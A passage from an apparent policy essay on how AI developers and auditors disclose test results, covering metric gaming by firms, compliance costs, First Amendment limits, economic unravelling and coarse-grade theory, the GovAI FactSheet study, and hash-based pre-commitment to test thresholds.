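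Statistical agencies protect people in small groups by hiding counts below a minimum, then hiding enough other counts that readers can't work out the missing ones by subtraction. An auditor could do the same and still publish most of the table. The minimum should be a number of people, because the risk of identifying someone depends on how many people are in the group. A percentage cut-off such as New York's 2% would still show a group of two out of 50.

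The drawback of publishing less is that small groups' results disappear from public view. This loses little in a single audit, because a rate based on five people is mostly chance. The losses add up over several years, so an auditor could pool a small group's results across years and publish them once they cover enough people.

### Gaming a published number

Once customers and regulators judge a company by a number, the company has a reason to improve the number in whatever way is easiest. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews research on hospital report cards, which publish figures such as death rates, and finds that the report cards can lead doctors to avoid the sickest patients. In an invented example, a surgeon has 90 ordinary patients, of whom 2% die, and ten very ill ones, of whom 20% die. The overall death rate is 3.8%. If the surgeon turns away the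 ten very ill patients, the rate falls to 2%, though the surgeon operates no better and ten people go without surgery.

A platform could raise the precision of its automated moderation by letting the software act only on the most obvious posts. This gaming is easier to spot if the platform must also publish recall, because recall would fall. A model developer could train its model on a public test, so some tests work only if the questions stay secret. The score and the number of questions can still be public.

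Dranove and Jin also note that a company that must publish whatever it finds may choose to find out less. A drug company that had to disclose every study of side effects might run fewer studies. For AI, this is a serious objection to laws that require publication but let the company decide whether to test. The best reply is to require testing too, as New York City does for hiring tools.

### Lawsuits and the cost to small firms

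A company that publishes measurements of its own bias gives plaintiffs evidence they would not get from a competitor that never measured. Some New York employers may have kept their audits private for this reason. A legislature could reduce the problem by specifying by law that a published ratio is not enough on its own to prove discrimination. Vague statements also carry legal risk, since New Mexico's second lawsuit against Meta was about what the company and its executives had said in public.

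Perault makes the investors' case in *AI Model Facts*, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Because the law punishes errors in a mandatory disclosure, a company has to pay people to check every line. A large company can spread this cost over far more revenue than a start-up can. If compliance cost $200,000 a year, it would take 0.02% of revenue at a company with $1 billion in sales and 10% at a start-up with $2 million. A start-up might also face different rules in each state.

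The usual response to the cost argument is to exempt small companies, as California does for summaries of risk assessments and the EU does for platform reports. These exemptions address most of that argument, at least for those laws.

Perault also argues that many mandates violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. US courts are most willing to accept compelled commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not "unduly burdensome". A federal appeals court rejected, on First Amendment grounds, a California requirement that online companies assess and report on risks to children. It held that the amendment's limits apply even when only the government receives the disclosure. In another case, it blocked a law that made social media companies report on their moderation policies.

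This argument is stronger against compulsory judgements than against compulsory figures. "952 of 1,000 requests refused" is a factual disclosure, while "we consider the risk low" is an opinion. If courts accept this distinction, a law like New York City's, which requires counts and ratios, may be safer from legal challenge than one that requires a developer to assess catastrophic risk. A company could still object that the choice of metric is controversial.

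Perault instead proposes requiring only developers of base models to publish a short fact sheet. It could list the model's release date, the date its training data ends, the languages it supports, the company's headquarters and a link to the terms of service. Scores on well-established benchmarks might also qualify. This would help customers choose between models, but apart from the benchmarks, nothing on the sheet would help them judge whether a model is safe. Andreessen Horowitz invests in companies that would have to comply with broader rules, so it has an interest in keeping the list short.

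### Why silence should give bad firms away

Some economists have argued that governments need not require disclosure at all. Grossman (1981) reached this result in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981) reached it independently in *Good News and Bad News*.

Suppose ten firms have safety scores of 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95, each firm knows only its own score, and publishing it is free. If every firm stays silent, buyers assume each scores the average, 50. The firm with 95 gains by publishing. The average of the other nine is then 45, so the firm with 85 publishes too. This continues down to the firm with 15, which publishes because buyers would otherwise assume it scores 10, the average of the last two firms. Only the firm with 5 stays silent, and buyers can infer its score from that. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

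Milgrom models a salesman who may conceal facts about a product but may not lie about them. The buyer assumes that anything missing is unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything that matters. The buyer is equally suspicious of vague statements. If the salesman says the product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer concludes that the product barely meets it. A reader this sceptical would take "passes our 95% threshold" to mean a score of about 95%.

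Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind unravelling and note that many of them are strong. Several clearly fail for AI.

| Assumption | Why it fails for AI |
|---|---|
| Quality has one dimension | A model can refuse weapons questions well and handle self-harm badly, and its developer can publish only the first result |
| Firms know their own quality | Some never ran the test, so a firm with a bad result can hide among them |
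| Disclosure is free | Companies face legal checks, lawsuits and the risk of publishing dangerous details |
| Buyers will pay for better quality | Employers buy hiring software, but applicants suffer if it is biased |
| Buyers assume the worst about silence | Many people do not |

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment that supports the last row. In a simple game, one player could reveal or withhold information and another had to act on it. Players with information revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the players who had to act were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Job applicants and chatbot users rarely get such feedback.

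Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones. If a company's scores on 20 tests were spread evenly between 0 and 100, its best three would average about 90, while all 20 would average 50. A reader who knew that there were 20 tests could allow for this. The number of tests is therefore as important as the denominator of any one test, but none of the laws on frontier models requires a developer to publish how many tests it ran.

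### When a pass mark informs readers better

A second economic argument defends coarse results such as "pass". Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, consider a certifier, such as a non-profit that awards environmental labels, that wants the public to know as much as possible. The certifier can measure every product exactly, but firms choose whether to apply, and applying takes time and effort.

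Suppose that applying costs each of the same ten firms as much as losing 42 points of reputation. If the certifier publishes exact scores, at most two firms apply. The firm with a score of 85 ends up with 85 − 42 = 43, which is better than the 40 that buyers would assume if it joined the eight firms that don't apply. The firm with 75 would end up with 33, so it doesn't apply.

If the certifier only announces which firms score above 50, five firms apply. Buyers assume that a firm that passes scores 75, the average of those five, and that a firm that doesn't scores 25. The firm with 55 gets 75 − 42 = 33, which is better than 25, but it would not have agreed to publish its own score.

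| What the certifier publishes | Firms that apply | What buyers assume | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 85 and 95 | Exact for two firms, 40 for the rest | 16 points |
| Pass, if above 50 | 55 to 95 | 75 for a pass, 25 for the rest | 12 points |
| Pass, if above 40, and the exact score from 90 | 45 to 95 | Exact for one firm, 65 for a pass, 20 for the rest | 10 points |

The third scheme, which Harbaugh and Rasmusen call "honors" grading, is like giving most students the same diploma but naming the best student. They prove that the most informative scheme is always either pass-fail or honors, never exact scores for everyone who applies.

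If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, however, the best pass mark is more accurate than exact scores only when applying costs more than about 0.31, or nearly a third of the whole scale. At a cost of *c*, the average squared error is 2c³/3 with exact scores and 1/48 with the best pass mark. Honors grading has an error of c³/6, so it is more accurate than exact scores at any cost low enough for firms to apply.

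The argument also works only if certification is voluntary, because the only advantage of coarse grades is that more firms apply. Governments can require exact figures. Of 174 voluntary environmental labels in rich countries, Harbaugh and Rasmusen found that only five gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five mandatory labels gave fine or exact grades. In the US, for instance, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance meets a standard, but the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use.

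The result therefore supports pass marks for voluntary schemes, such as an auditor's seal for AI products, but gives little support to a developer that publishes "below the threshold" under a mandatory law. The certifier in the model is also independent, measures perfectly and picks the pass mark that informs the public best, whereas a developer that sets its own mark has other motives.

### What readers do with detail

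Publishing more doesn't help if nobody can use it. *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024), written for the non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, reviewed 37 proposed ways of documenting AI and 21 empirical studies. Only eight of the 37 proposals came with evidence to guide their design or test whether they worked. In one study of 23 practitioners, those who received documentation about a dataset were more likely to notice ethical problems unprompted, but people struggled to plan a solution with or without the documentation.

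Winecoff and Bogen conclude that too much detail overwhelms readers and too little leaves out what matters. They found that AI practitioners often skim a document and then arrange a meeting to ask questions. Ordinary consumers may not even skim a disclosure. Dranove and Jin note that most are unaware of hospital report cards, although newspaper coverage seems to help.

That coverage suggests that a table can help people who never read it, if a journalist, researcher or rival does. In New York, six researchers found impossible ratios in the hiring audits, and any applicant can now benefit from their work. A company can also publish both a table and a summary. Reuel and colleagues' evaluation database presents the same record in one view for researchers and another for policy readers.

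#### The GovAI FactSheet

The FactSheet is an example of a disclosure form that companies may answer however they like. The GovAI Coalition, which US state and local governments founded in 2023, uses it to ask AI vendors 23 open-ended questions on topics such as training data, performance and bias. Vendors must complete the form to join the coalition or sell to member agencies. The coalition publishes many of the answers in a searchable register.

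Kuehnert and colleagues collected 39 completed FactSheets, and two of the researchers scored each one from 1 to 3 on several subjects. Vendors did best at explaining what a product was for, and 16 of the 39 got full marks. On training data, 22 got the lowest mark. One vendor wrote only that its data came from "diverse, open-source datasets curated from the Internet".

Of the 39, 21 gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a metric without giving a number for it. Others gave a number without describing the test, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None had used a public dataset, so nobody could compare products. One vendor reported that its product cut the time needed to write a report by 70% to 90%, which is useful to a buyer but does not measure mistakes in the reports.

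The interviews help explain these answers. Vendors saw a public register as a place to advertise, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Some buyers didn't want technical detail either. A finance specialist at a city agency asked only how the product solved the problem.

Employers in New York City who publish an audit must print counts and rates, and outsiders have found errors in them. The city's hiring law is only partly comparable to the FactSheet, because the law has fines and requires an independent auditor, while the FactSheet has neither. Still, companies will often answer with a paragraph if the question allows it.

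The study also contains some evidence for keeping disclosures private. One official recalled a vendor that answered frankly, if imperfectly, because it trusted the agency and "knew it wasn't a 'gotcha'". Kuehnert and colleagues recommend that agencies use the FactSheet to start a conversation and rely on audits, trials and their own tests to judge quality. They volunteered with the coalition during the study, so they may be inclined to value the form.

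### Designs in between

There are several ways to keep sensitive material private while still publishing more than a conclusion. One is to give a regulator the full data and the public a summary, as the European code for model developers does. This keeps dangerous details from the public, and it also protects trade secrets if the regulator's files are exempt from records requests. But the public has to trust that officials have the time and skill to read what they receive.

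Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that California's law gives the state no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, so officials must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and their own suspicions. ARI wants outside audits and federal agencies with the power to set standards. Neither would require a company to publish its test logs, so much of what ARI asks for is compatible with confidentiality.

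When a regulator can't check a company's claims, outside reviewers who sign a confidentiality agreement can. They can ask for the underlying records and publish their own view, as METR did with Anthropic's survey of its staff. The public doesn't see the evidence but gets a second opinion, which is worth less if the company chooses the reviewer or can block publication.

Ranges suit small counts and commercial figures, such as "fewer than ten applicants" or "one to ten million records", but they are a poor way to report safety results. If a developer reports refusal rates in five-point bands, a fall from 94.9% to 90.1% stays within the same band, although the model now fails almost twice as often. A much smaller fall, from 95.0% to 94.9%, moves the result into a lower band.

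Delayed release works for details that become harmless with time. A developer could publish its test questions after it stops using them, so that outsiders could check the grading without spoiling the test. But developers now replace models within months, and a reader who gets the evidence a year later may be checking a model that few people still use. Delay also doesn't suit tests of a model's weapons knowledge, because instructions for making a weapon stay dangerous.

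The last option is for a company to commit to a test and a threshold before it sees any results. It can do this with almost no loss of secrecy by writing down the questions, grading rules and pass mark and publishing a *hash* of the file, a short code computed from its contents. The hash reveals nothing useful about the questions, but any later change to the file would produce a different hash. When the company eventually shows the file to a regulator or the public, they can use the hash to confirm that the company wrote the rules first.

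Committing to a threshold in advance would stop a company from moving it to fit the result. It would also limit repeated attempts if the company had to register every run. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of passing by luck, that chance rises to about 41% when the company can run the test five times with fresh requests and publish only the best result.

However, a commitment is of little use if its content is weak. ARI points out that under SB 53 a company could openly declare that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. It could also drop a commitment by publishing a new policy.
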